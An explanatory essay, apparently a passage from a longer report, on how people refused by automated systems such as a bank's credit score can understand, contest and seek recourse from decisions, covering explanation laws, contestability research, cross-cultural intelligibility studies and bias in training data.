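| GDPR, Article 15 | She asks after the refusal | Which three facts about her the bank used and how, perhaps with the remark that a clean payment record would have brought her to 74 |
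| AI Act, Article 86 | She asks, and the formula counts as a high-risk AI system | That the score settled the matter, and that the missed payment was one of the main elements |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | The bank writes to her, and explains more if she asks | That software assessed her, which database the bank searched and what it found there; on request, how the assessment worked |
| UK data protection and credit law | The bank informs her, and explains more if she asks | That the decision was automated, how to object and which bureau supplied data; on request, the logic involved |
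| US credit law | The bank writes to her after any refusal | "Missed payments", possibly "length of residence", the bureau's name and her right to a free copy of her file |

The American letter is the least informative about the model, but it might help the most people, because it can reach applicants who have never heard of a right to explanation and it directs them to the file where an error would be. The European explanation is better for someone who asks for it, particularly if it includes a counterfactual she can use to plan. Very few people use their right to see their data, so the consumer credit rules may matter more in practice than the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. The two kinds of duty are compatible, and a lender could easily print the reasons and one or two counterfactuals in the same letter.

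None of these laws requires the bank to explain the choices behind its rule. Mira can learn that she needed 70 points, but nobody has to tell her why the bank set the cut-off there. If the German Federal Court is right, the GDPR also doesn't entitle her to know how reliable the score is. She could receive an accurate account of how the bank applied its rule to her without learning whether people who score 64 usually repay.

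## Contesting a decision and changing its outcome

Once Mira has an explanation, she can accept the refusal and try to qualify next time, which researchers call recourse. Or she can contest the refusal by arguing that the bank made a mistake and should reverse its decision.

To seek recourse, Mira has to know which changes would be enough, which of them she can make, and whether the bank will still use the same rule once she has made them. To contest the refusal, she has to know what the bank recorded about her, where each fact came from and what it left out. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, trace the difference between recourse and contestation to what the applicant believes. An applicant who seeks recourse agrees that, as things stand, she would not have repaid the loan, while one who contests the refusal believes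 that she would have. If the bank sends Mira only advice on how to qualify, it is assuming that the refusal was correct.

### Wrong by the bank's own standard

Freiesleben and colleagues define a correct decision by the aims and the level of risk that the decision-maker has chosen. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. If y is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would not, the normatively correct decision is simply

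**d\* = y**

Nobody can observe y in advance, so the bank has to go by her features, x, and choose a threshold τ for the risk it will take. The epistemically correct decision is

**d(x) = 1 if P(Y = 1 | x) > τ, and 0 otherwise**

where P(Y = 1 | x) is the true probability that someone with her features repays. The bank doesn't know that probability, and its records may be wrong. Its actual decision therefore depends on the model's estimate p̂ and the recorded features x̃:

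**d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise**

A refusal is normatively contestable if d̂(x̃) differs from d\*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x). If the bank's cut-off of 70 points corresponds to a 90% chance of repayment and an applicant's true chance is 85%, the bank is epistemically correct to refuse her, although she would probably have repaid. (Mira's bank accepts people who exactly meet the cut-off, but under these definitions they would be refused.)

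Freiesleben and colleagues do not use "normatively" to mean "morally", so they leave aside other objections Mira might raise, such as that the cut-off is too high or that no bank should use addresses. This makes their account narrow, but it is practical because most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, and a bank is more likely to accept an argument based on its own rules.

### Errors somewhere in the neighbourhood

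Many scholars have hoped that explanations would expose mistakes by conflicting with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even assuming common sense is right, such a conflict shows only that the model is wrong about either the applicant or someone similar to her.

Their first example combines a counterfactual with the rule of thumb that very similar people should get the same decision. A model they trained on German credit records refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks, but would have approved a request for 1,382. If both requests deserve the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them. However, both may deserve a refusal, and the mistake would then be approving the larger loan. In that case, the applicant has found a fault in the model but has no claim to the money.

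LIME's explanations can conflict with another intuition, that asking for a larger loan should not improve one's chances. For the same applicant, LIME gave the amount requested a positive weight. If LIME's approximation is close enough, some of the model's probabilities for similar applicants must be wrong. But a wrong probability can still be on the right side of the threshold. In one counterexample, the true probability is 0.6, the model's estimate is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5. The model also has the trend backwards, yet it decides correctly for all the similar applicants.

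Anchors, a later method from the inventors of LIME, searches for conditions under which a model almost always makes the same decision. In another model trained on the German records, one such set of conditions included a loan period of more than 31.5 months, and the model refused all 83 past applicants who met them. Suppose an applicant who was refused under these conditions believes that a certain level of savings is reason enough to grant even a long loan. If she is right, the model is wrong to refuse people who meet the conditions and have those savings, but she may not have the savings herself. If she does, her refusal was wrong, but she could have concluded that from the savings rule without using Anchors.

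These proofs concern explanations combined with intuitions. Explanations are more useful to someone who also knows a relevant fact about herself. Mira can't show that she was wrongly refused just from the explanation "With a clean payment record you would have scored 74." Once she finds out that the missed payment wasn't hers, she can use both facts to make her case.

### Three grounds for reversing the refusal

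Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision. Mira could have all of them.

| Ground | Mira's evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data | The missed payment was a namesake's | 74 points, approved |
| Predictive multiplicity | An equally accurate model treats her differently | 70 points, approved |
| Overruling evidence | She has paid her rent for years | The rule cannot score it |

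The applicant's strongest ground for contesting the refusal is that the bank used incorrect data about her. If the bank's model is right and would have approved her on her true record, then the refusal was a mistaken judgment. The bank could deny this only by doubting the model it uses for everyone else.

Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models disagree about a person. Suppose the bank's analysts had trained a second rule that was just as accurate on the old loans:

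**Score = 50 + 0.75 × income − 10 × missed payments**

This rule ignores addresses and gives more weight to income, so even with the false missed payment, Mira scores 50 + 30 − 10 = 70 and gets her loan. Models that disagree in this way can come from the same training process and differ only because of arbitrary choices, such as the starting point of a random number generator. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the disagreement is a basis for contesting the decision unless the bank has a good reason to prefer the model it used.

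They also calculate how much it proves. If the bank trains 100 such models and 30 would approve Mira, then either those 30 are wrong about her or the other 70 are. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In general,

**P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)**

The smaller share is at most half, so this bound cannot show that a refusal was more likely wrong than right. The bound seems too weak to force a reversal, but it is a good reason for someone to look at the file again. The models must also be a random sample, chosen without regard to the applicant, or she could keep searching until she found one that approved her. A single rival rule like the one above would be weak evidence.

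Overruling evidence concerns facts that the model never considered. The bank's rule doesn't consider rent, so a score of 64 could be the best possible estimate from its three features and still be inaccurate for Mira. The bank probably has no other model that includes rent, so she would have to argue that years of on-time payments make up for the six points she lacks, and the bank would have to judge how much weight to give them.

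Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground with a theorem that ideal models make no more mistakes on average when they use additional evidence. As stated, the theorem is true only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 91% chance of repaying and a bank requires 90%. The bank approves all of them, and nine default. Suppose instead that the bank first learns from new evidence that 50 are certain to repay and the other 50 have an 82% chance. It refuses the second group, 41 of whom would have repaid, so it makes 41 mistakes instead of nine. The bank may still prefer this result, because a 90% threshold implies that it considers a default nine times as bad as refusing a good payer. Mira gains by volunteering her rent record, but good payers as a group might lose if the bank collected everyone's.

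### Scores that nobody could check

Mira can correct her score because she can recalculate it, but teachers in Houston could not recalculate theirs. Their school district rated them with a statistical model from the software company SAS that used test results to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress. The district treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept its method secret, the district didn't check the scores, and an expert working for the teachers could not reproduce them.

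In May 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a federal court allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. Under the US Constitution, a public employer that takes away a protected job must give the employee a fair chance to defend it, and the teachers had no meaningful way to find errors in their scores. The court rejected their separate argument that using the scores was irrational, and it did not find that any particular score was wrong.

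Finding an error might not have helped much, because each teacher's score depended on the scores of others, and correcting one meant rerunning the whole analysis. The judge did not think SAS had to disclose its secrets. He reasoned that if a public agency cannot reconcile a secret algorithm with fair procedure, the remedy is to stop the agency from using it to make such decisions. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

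### A right to test the model

*Beyond Explanation* argues that people need access to evidence in far more disputes than this one. It analyses 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, counting a settlement of at least $50,000 as a success. Among resolved cases, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109. Those without access succeeded in one of 11, or one of 13 by another count in the paper. Better explanations made no visible difference, since all four people who received detailed explanations but no access lost.

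The work acknowledges that these figures do not show that access causes success, since lawyers avoid cases they can't prove. Its classification of borderline cases is also a problem, because it recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for people who have a strong case to begin with. The figures are therefore weak evidence that access helps, though they fit the Houston teachers' experience.

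It proposes a remedy called counterfactual interrogation. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. She could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her application and see the score for each. The organisation would have to use the same version of the model that made the decision. The applicant would choose which changes to test, whereas in an ordinary counterfactual explanation the organisation chooses which change to mention.

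In one invented example, a hiring system rejects Maria, who is 58, because she scored 0.42 and needed 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The higher score would not get her the job, but it would be grounds for an appeal in which the employer has to justify the difference. A change that moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points would also be grounds for an appeal, even if she were still rejected.

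Mira could enter a clean payment record and see that it brings her score to 74. She would still need the credit bureau or her own bank statements to prove that the record should be clean. She also couldn't find out how much her rent payments would count, because the test has no field for them.

### Cost, secrecy and gaming

The cost of helping people contest decisions depends on their grounds. The bank already has Mira's data and can recalculate her score instantly, so it can hardly object to the expense of correcting an error. Measuring predictive multiplicity means training many models, but the bank can use the same set for all its applicants. Reviewing overruling evidence is the most expensive, since someone has to read it. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't afford to help people contest its decisions, perhaps it should not automate them.

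*Beyond Explanation* expects few people to use the right to test. Americans file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, equal to about 4% of the 200 million people who use credit, and each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle. The paper estimates that testing systems would add less than 10% to the cost of deployment, but nobody has run such a scheme on a large scale. The right would be less valuable if few people used it, especially if those who most need it are the least likely to try. The proposal therefore includes publicly funded help and standard sets of tests that run on request.

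As with counterfactuals, the secrecy objection is more serious for simple models. Mira could recover every number in her bank's formula with only four queries, one with her real figures and one for each feature she changes. But the bank's interest in secrecy is weak if the law already makes it explain how it weighs her data, as Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires of SCHUFA. The Houston ruling suggests that a right to keep a model secret does not necessarily include a right to use it against people.

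Gaming is a danger mainly where nobody checks the information that applicants supply. A job applicant could use the tests to find the phrases that a hiring system rewards. Mira could learn that income matters, but she would still need payslips to prove hers. Even a few queries might help criminals evade fraud detection, so the proposal would let only licensed representatives run the tests there.

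Organisations could also cheat by making their test version behave better than the one they really use, much as some carmakers did with emissions tests. The proposal includes unannounced inspections, logs and penalties to address this, but these would need a regulator with time and expertise.

### Asking for a justification instead

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, thinks consumers should ask for a justification of a decision, which he distinguishes from an explanation. He points out that technical explanations of AI are often comparable to a report of which neurons fired in a judge's brain during a trial, which nobody expects a judge to give. We expect the judge to state the facts and the law and to argue from them to the result. A judge who relies on an expert also has to do more than report that the expert has decided, and Górski would hold a bank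 that relies on a credit bureau to the same standard.

Such a justification would set out the facts of Mira's case, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and an argument connecting them to the refusal. It would also explain why the bank considers each type of data relevant. Górski reports that lawyers were unsure what to make of the technical explanations he and his colleagues showed them, which included passages of text with the influential parts highlighted. Consumers would probably find such explanations no easier to interpret.

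This would help Mira with the objections that Freiesleben and colleagues set aside, because if the bank had to defend its use of addresses, she could challenge that defence. But a justification can be convincing without giving the real reasons for the decision, and Górski describes justification as persuasive. He suggests that language models could write justifications, with logical rules to support them because the models sometimes invent facts. A bank could then produce a well-argued letter for every refusal, including mistaken ones.

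Testing would be a useful check on such letters. If the bank says it refused Mira because of her low income, she can enter a higher income and see whether the decision changes. The two proposals work better together than Górski's title suggests, because a justification gives her reasons to dispute and a test lets her find out whether those reasons affected the decision.

### When advice on recourse fails

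If the missed payment really is Mira's and her rent record doesn't change the bank's decision, she may have to settle for recourse. Some advice is useless because the applicant can't act on it. Górski's example is telling an applicant that the bank would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. Advice to cancel credit cards would be more realistic. Mira can't undo a genuine missed payment either, so she would learn only what to avoid in future from a counterfactual with a clean record.

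Other advice fails because one change causes another. Mira needs an income of 52,000 euros if everything else stays the same. Suppose she finds a job that pays this in another city and moves there. Her time at her address falls to zero and her score is 50 + 26 − 10 + 0 = 66, so the bank will refuse her again even though she followed the advice. After the move, she would need an income of 60,000 euros.

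Waiting may not be enough, even if she doesn't move. Three more years at her address would raise her score to 70, but only if her income doesn't fall. If it fell to 38,000 euros, she would score 69. The bank may also have retrained its model or raised its cut-off by then. It could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would then bear the risk that lending conditions get worse, and it would probably give more cautious advice.

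The bank also has a reason to change its rule if many applicants follow the advice. Under the definition that Freiesleben and colleagues use, successful recourse changes both the decision and whether the person would repay. Staying at an address only for the points changes just the decision. If many did this, time at an address would predict repayment less well. The bank would then have to give it less weight, and applicants who had waited three years for the points would gain nothing by having stayed.

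### Do explanations discourage appeals?

An explanation can also affect whether people contest a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. The researchers told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation.

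With an explanation, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had earlier found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people saw a smaller fairness gap between AI and human judges when the AI's rulings were easier to interpret.

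The participants only imagined losing a case, so they had less at stake than people who really lose one, and on average they still leaned slightly towards appealing. But if explanations do reduce appeals, they save courts and banks money even when the original decisions were wrong. The importance of respect also suggests that part of the benefit came from receiving any explanation at all, so a polite but vague letter might achieve much the same.

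Fewer appeals are good for the people affected only if the decisions were correct. Mira would be more likely to appeal after reading that she had missed a payment, because she knows she paid. If the letter mentioned only her "credit profile", she might trust the bank and leave the error in her file. An explanation that serves people like her should make them more likely to appeal wrong decisions and less likely to appeal correct ones. Researchers could test this by putting a factual error into half of the imagined rulings and seeing whether a good explanation helps people notice it.

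## What makes an explanation intelligible across cultures and levels of education

An explanation is intelligible to a person if she can understand it and use it for her purpose. An auditor checking the bank's model needs different things from an applicant like Mira, who is deciding whether to complain, so the same text can be clear to the auditor and useless to her. Faithfulness doesn't depend on the reader. Telling Mira that her missed payment had a SHAP value of −8 would be faithful, but few applicants could use that information. If the bank blamed her age, she would understand at once, but the explanation would be unfaithful because the bank's rule doesn't use age.

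An explanation can also persuade people without being faithful or intelligible. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 participants. Those who saw an explanation with each of a model's recommendations were more likely to accept them, even when the recommendations were wrong. So a bank that judged its letters by how few applicants complained would learn little about whether anyone understood them.

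### Feeling informed and being informed

People's own reports of whether they understand an explanation can be unreliable. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) studied HR managers who used software that recommends job candidates. Counterfactuals and explanations of the model's criteria either had no effect on the managers' actual understanding or reduced it, particularly among those with low or medium knowledge of AI. Managers who knew more about AI were more likely to feel that the explanations helped but understood less overall, possibly because they were overconfident.

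*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a similar problem among people assessing loan applications, who understood counterfactuals less well than feature-based explanations. This casts some doubt on the suggestion by the EU's Court of Justice that counterfactuals could make decisions intelligible. However, participants in both experiments were judging other people's applications, and Mira would probably find it easier to understand one sentence about her own life.

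A language model could also explain the explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), AI-written descriptions of seven types of explanatory chart made people feel they understood the charts better, and the gain did not depend on their education. But the experiment measured only perceived understanding, and the HR managers show that this can be far from actual understanding.

Professional developers may also struggle to write intelligible explanations. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) asked developers to explain a medical system to patients and nurses. The researchers judged almost all of the explanations likely to be incomprehensible to these readers, partly because they used terms such as "confusion matrix". Changing the policy that the developers had to follow made no meaningful difference. The researchers did not test the explanations on real patients, but the result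 suggests that legislators may not get intelligible explanations simply by requiring them in a statute.

### Inner states and outer circumstances

Some readers might find even a clearly written explanation unsatisfying because of the kind of explanation it is. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, argue that most current methods suit people from individualist cultures, who tend to see the self as independent of others, whereas people from collectivist cultures tend to see it as bound up with others.

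The argument starts from psychological studies of how people explain behaviour. Participants in individualist countries such as the United States mainly cited a person's attitudes, character or beliefs. Participants in India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often cited social norms, the difficulty of a task or economic circumstances. For example, explaining a bank robbery by what the robber wanted fits the first pattern, while explaining it by his poverty fits the second.

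Explanations of AI mostly cite factors inside the model, and many use mental words such as "thinks" or "knows". Peters and Carman call these explanations internalist. Externalist explanations refer to context, rules, social functions or other people's behaviour. The table paraphrases three of their paired examples and adds one for Mira.

| System | Internalist | Externalist |
|---|---|---|
| Learning app | The app thinks this exercise matches your level | For most users at your level, this exercise was a match |
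| Shape classifier | The program knows the shape because it recognises certain factors | The program's task is to give this label when those factors are present |
| Prediction tool | I am confident, to a stated degree, because of similar past cases | The answer will be correct, because my task is to find the likeliest result from past cases |
| Mira's bank | The system believes that you may not repay | The bank lends only to applicants with 70 points, and you have 64 |

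Peters and Carman conclude that many people in collectivist cultures, which by one estimate make up 70% of the world's population, may find internalist explanations unsatisfactory and less trustworthy.

The argument is strongest for explanations that describe a model as if it had a mind, because the psychological studies concern human behaviour. But Peters and Carman also class an explanation as internalist if it reports which features influenced the model's output. By that definition, "Your missed payment lowered your score by ten points" is internalist, even though it refers to a rule and an event and attributes no beliefs to anyone. It isn't obvious that a reader in Seoul would find that sentence less natural than a reader in Chicago.

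The externalist version would also help many Western applicants, because it mentions the bank's cut-off instead of what the system "believes".

### Who took part in the research

Peters and Carman also reviewed 206 studies, published between 2012 and mid-2022, in which researchers asked people about explanations of AI decisions. Of these, 183 tested internalist explanations and only seven considered external factors such as social rules or functions. In 193 of the studies (93.7%), the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect their results.

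Almost half of the studies did not report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 (81.3%) sampled only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. Another 11 had mixed samples, and nine sampled only people from other countries. In 75 of the 107 (70.1%), the researchers drew conclusions about people or users in general, and 63 of those 75 had only Western participants.

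Peters and Carman object that the researchers drew broad conclusions from narrow samples without giving any reason to think that culture was irrelevant. Those conclusions may still be true, but there is some evidence that culture matters. One of their examples of an overly broad claim is Miller's statement that people rarely expect to hear the complete cause of an event. In other studies they list, Korean participants wanted more contextual information than Americans did when explaining behaviour, and Malaysians preferred more detailed explanations where Americans favoured simpler ones. A bank that cut its letters to one or two reasons because of Miller's review might therefore be relying on a preference specific to some cultures.

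Miller's finding that explanations are contrastive may also be less general than it seems. According to AI-ALOE, a US research institute, Wang and colleagues tested how 87 people responded to AI explanations in everyday situations. How easy an explanation was to understand mattered most, and contrasting the outcome with an alternative often had a negative effect. People may think in contrasts but still dislike explanations that spell them out.

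Peters and Carman acknowledge limits in their review. They searched only for publications in English, so they may have missed much Chinese research, and they used countries as a stand-in for cultures. They also warn that labels such as "collectivist" can stereotype people, since every country contains great variety. Most importantly, none of the 206 studies compared how people respond to internalist and externalist explanations, so their main prediction was untested.

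### What later experiments found

No experiment since then appears to have made that comparison across cultures, although several have come close.

*Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors* (2024) compared explanations that cite an AI agent's goals with explanations that cite its beliefs. Holistic thinkers, who pay more attention to context, tended to prefer goals, while analytic thinkers tended to prefer beliefs. Preferences also varied with gender, religion, education and party affiliation. The results suggest that people living in the same place could want different explanations. But goals and beliefs are both inner states, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would prefer explanations that cite circumstances.

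In *The Influence of Content and Explainability*, Said, Kang and Potinteu showed a chatbot to 297 people in Germany and South Korea and varied how much contextual information it gave. The Korean participants trusted it more overall. The effects of country, topic and contextual information depended on one another, so the results do not fit easily with a simple rule that Koreans need more context. The study mainly measured trust and attitudes, and a person can trust a chatbot without understanding it.

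In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Japanese participants kept slightly more of an AI-written draft when it used the indirect style common in Japan, with average retention scores of 0.904 against 0.869. American participants showed no significant preference for a direct draft. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems with different ethical features. Transparency was among the three most valued principles overall, but preferences varied by country and by use. The largest group, 47% of participants, had no particular preference except for responsibility. These people may care more about who answers for a decision than about how the system reached it.

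Dividing countries into Western and non-Western also looks less useful than it did. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), people in Japan and South Korea, like Americans and Germans, saw AI as less humanlike than people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and three other countries did. An earlier study in Peters and Carman's list found almost the opposite, with non-Western participants stressing how artificial a virtual agent was.

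This evidence supports the claim that people differ in the explanations they want, but it gives a bank very little basis for using an applicant's nationality to predict which explanation she wants. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also notes that direct cross-cultural studies of what people want are still scarce.

### Health workers in rural India

Schooling and experience with software may matter more than culture. The most detailed evidence comes from *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a study based on interviews with 35 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, a poor state in northern India. All were women, and 28 had at most a high-school education. Each used an app that simulated diagnosing jaundice from a photograph of a yellow-tinted doll, then showed simplified LIME and SHAP explanations in Hindi. These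 highlighted the parts of the body that had most influenced the prediction.

All 35 women struggled, and only one could use the colour scale properly. Most thought the highlighted areas were the parts of the baby that had jaundice. When the pictures weren't in front of them, they correctly explained that jaundice affects the whole body, so the explanation had temporarily displaced accurate knowledge. Several read a row of pictures showing the evidence for different diagnoses as the story of one baby falling ill. One thought "95% confidence" was a body temperature.

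Colours caused trouble because the women already knew them from public health materials, where green means safe and red means danger. The researchers had therefore removed red before the interviews. They then tried pink, and finally replaced colours with shapes and written labels. This helped a few women, but most still saw symptoms.

The women also trusted the app too much. One told the researchers that "a machine can never be wrong". When an explanation conflicted with what the women knew about jaundice, they doubted themselves. An explanation is supposed to help people notice mistakes, but here it strengthened their trust in a program that was not diagnosing anything.

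The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effects of schooling, culture and unfamiliar software. The HR managers, who work in offices full of software, also misunderstood explanations, which suggests that the methods caused much of the misunderstanding. LIME and SHAP were made for people who build models, and simplifying the pictures doesn't change the kind of information they provide. A health worker wants to know whether the baby is ill and what to do, and a map of influential pixels shows neither.

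### Translation, speech and go-betweens

The Hindi word closest to "predicted" also means "prophecy". Because of this, one health worker concluded that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real one. The mistranslation led her to a sensible view of the app, but a borrower who read that her default had been prophesied might reasonably give up. Okolo and colleagues suggest that researchers from different regions compile a dictionary of AI terms in local languages.

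The women seldom read anything on the screen except the diagnosis unless the researchers asked them to, so a short spoken explanation may work better than a written one. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025), a preliminary study of people who use software without seeing the screen, found that simplified explanations seemed to work better than detailed ones. But a spoken explanation leaves the listener with nothing to show an adviser, so if the bank phones Mira, it should also send her the figures in writing.

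Despite their confusion, the health workers wanted explanations, partly so that they could pass them on. Two said that patients trusted them more when they used visual aids, and others expected parents to take a diagnosis more seriously if they knew the reasons for it. Unlike a letter, a trusted person can answer questions and notice when someone is confused. Indiana's welfare claimants lost this help when they could no longer phone a caseworker.

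But a go-between also decides what to leave out. One health worker thought explaining too much would make villagers panic, and a worker who believes machines are never wrong will probably pass that belief on. *Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI* (Okolo, 2023) urges researchers to consider how age, caste, gender and religion affect power within a community, and notes that people in some cultures often share their phones. If a woman is refused a loan and her husband's relative explains why, she may hear a version that suits the relative. A loan officer also has a conflict of interest, so the go-between should preferably be someone neither the bank nor the family controls.

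Some people receive no explanation. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in parts of Tanzania without a trained human reader. Patients do not learn that software analysed their X-rays or how often it errs, and they have no formal way to ask for a human check. Brown and Yamoah drew on published accounts of such systems and did not interview patients. Their minimum standard includes an explanation adapted to the local setting, informed consent and the possibility of human override.

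There is less evidence about credit. *Grounding Explainability Within the Context of Global South in XAI* (Singh, Slupczynski and colleagues, 2022) proposed working with marginalised communities in rural India on what explainability should mean to people who cannot read. It suggested bank lending as one possible case and reported no results.

### Explanation laws in Asia and Latin America

Outside Europe and the United States, several large countries give people some right to an explanation, but few of their rules concern its form.

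China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people ask for an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. It also requires organisations to use clear, easily understood language when they tell people how they handle personal data.

South Korea's rules are more specific. Since March 2024, its Personal Information Protection Act has let people request an explanation of a fully automated decision. The decree that implements the Act calls for a concise and meaningful explanation, and allows organisations to use videos, pictures and charts when they publish the criteria behind their automated decisions. Under a separate law on credit information, a borrower can ask for the result of an automated assessment, its main criteria and an outline of the data behind it. She can also submit information in her favour,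 so Mira could cite her rent payments.

Brazil's General Data Protection Law gives people the right to request a review of a solely automated decision and to receive clear and adequate information about its criteria and procedures. Companies can withhold trade secrets, but the data protection authority may then audit the system for discrimination.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people no right to an explanation of an automated decision, but it requires organisations that ask for consent to offer their notices in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution. The government's rules of November 2025 gave organisations eighteen months to prepare for most of the Act's duties. Banking rules come closer to what Mira needs, because India's central bank has long required banks to state in writing the main reasons for rejecting a loan. It has also told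 non-bank lenders to write to borrowers in the local language or another language the borrower understands.

Of the four, India therefore has the weakest general right to an explanation and the most practical rules about language. Combining Korea's rules on content with India's rules on language would be better than either alone. None of these provisions requires an organisation to check whether anyone understood what it sent.

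### Adapting the form and keeping the content

If the bank sends everyone the same letter, only people who read easily get an explanation, which is a good reason to adapt letters to their readers. But adapted explanations may contain less information. In the table above, the internalist version of the prediction tool's message includes the tool's confidence in its answer, while the externalist version only states that the answer will be correct. A user who received the externalist version because of her nationality would lose the one detail that might have made her cautious.

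Stereotypes are another danger, especially if a language model adapts the explanation. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared the advice of three leading models with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. Japanese respondents were more individualist than Germans, but all three models' advice for Japan was more collectivist than the Japanese answers. A bank that told such a model to write "for a Japanese customer" might get a letter that reflects stereotypes in the model's training data more than the views of real Japanese customers.

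It is probably safest to fix the minimum content of an explanation and let the applicant choose its form. Mira should learn which facts the bank used and where they came from, how much each one counted, what score she needed, how often the bank's predictions are wrong, and who can correct a mistake. She could choose the language, whether the explanation is spoken or written, and how much background it includes. A short version could come first, as long as it didn't replace the full one.

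Someone might object that this minimum is Western because it assumes an individual who handles her own affairs, while in some places families make such decisions together. *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds* (2025) gives the minimum some support. Relying on oneself was the most common preference across the cultures it studied, though the preference was weaker where people see themselves mainly in relation to others. A person who wants to consult her family also needs an explanation she can show them.

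A harder problem is that form and content can't be fully separated, as the word for "prophecy" shows. The bank could test each explanation on applicants, since expert approval of a translation can't settle this. After a sample of applicants from each language and level of schooling had received the explanation, the bank could ask them which facts counted against them, what would have changed the result, and where they would report an error. If one group did much worse than the others, the bank would have to change the form for that group and test it again, without removing any content.

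## What explanations show and hide when training data are biased

Mira could understand every word of the bank's letter and still not know whether the bank's rule is fair to people like her. If discrimination shaped the past loans used to set the rule's weights, the rule may repeat that discrimination, and even an accurate explanation of the rule will give her no reason to suspect a problem.

### How bias gets into the data

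A model can learn discrimination from past decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its own earlier admission decisions as training data. The program reproduced the staff's bias against women and people with an immigrant background. Repayment records can also carry discrimination. If a bank used to charge members of an ethnic minority higher interest, more of them will have defaulted, and the group will look riskier than it would have on normal terms.

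Bias can also come from the target, the outcome that the designer trains the model to predict. Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on work by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, imagines an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to be poorer and live further from work, this target puts them at a disadvantage even when they are better at the job.

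Some groups may be missing from the data or appear in the wrong proportions. A bank that has had few customers from a recently arrived minority knows little about which of them repay, so its rule will mostly reflect what predicts repayment among everyone else. Police data can over-represent a group instead. Officers who patrol an immigrant neighbourhood heavily will record more crime there even if the true level is average, and a model trained on their records will recommend patrolling there again.

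A bank's records also don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. If loan officers used to refuse almost everyone from one district, the records contain no evidence that they were wrong, so a model trained on those records can't learn that they were. Mira's bank could narrow this gap by approving a small random share of the applicants who score below 70 and tracking whether they repay, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

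Deleting ethnicity from the data does not prevent bias, because other features, such as postal codes, can act as proxies for ethnicity. The main case in Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, is COMPAS, Northpointe's risk score for US courts. COMPAS does not use ethnicity, but journalists found in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled higher risk. Proxies are hard to remove because many predict the outcome in their own right. For example, income is related to ethnicity in many countries, but no bank would lend without asking about income.

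### When cost stood in for need

American hospitals and insurers use software to find patients who would benefit from extra care, such as a dedicated nurse or additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used program. They had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, which outside researchers rarely have.

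The program automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The designers deliberately left out race, but they trained the program to predict the cost of a patient's care over the following year. It did this well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among equally ill patients, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, partly because they had more trouble getting care and trusted the health system less. A program that predicts their costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill they are. Without this bias, the share of Black patients among those selected automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

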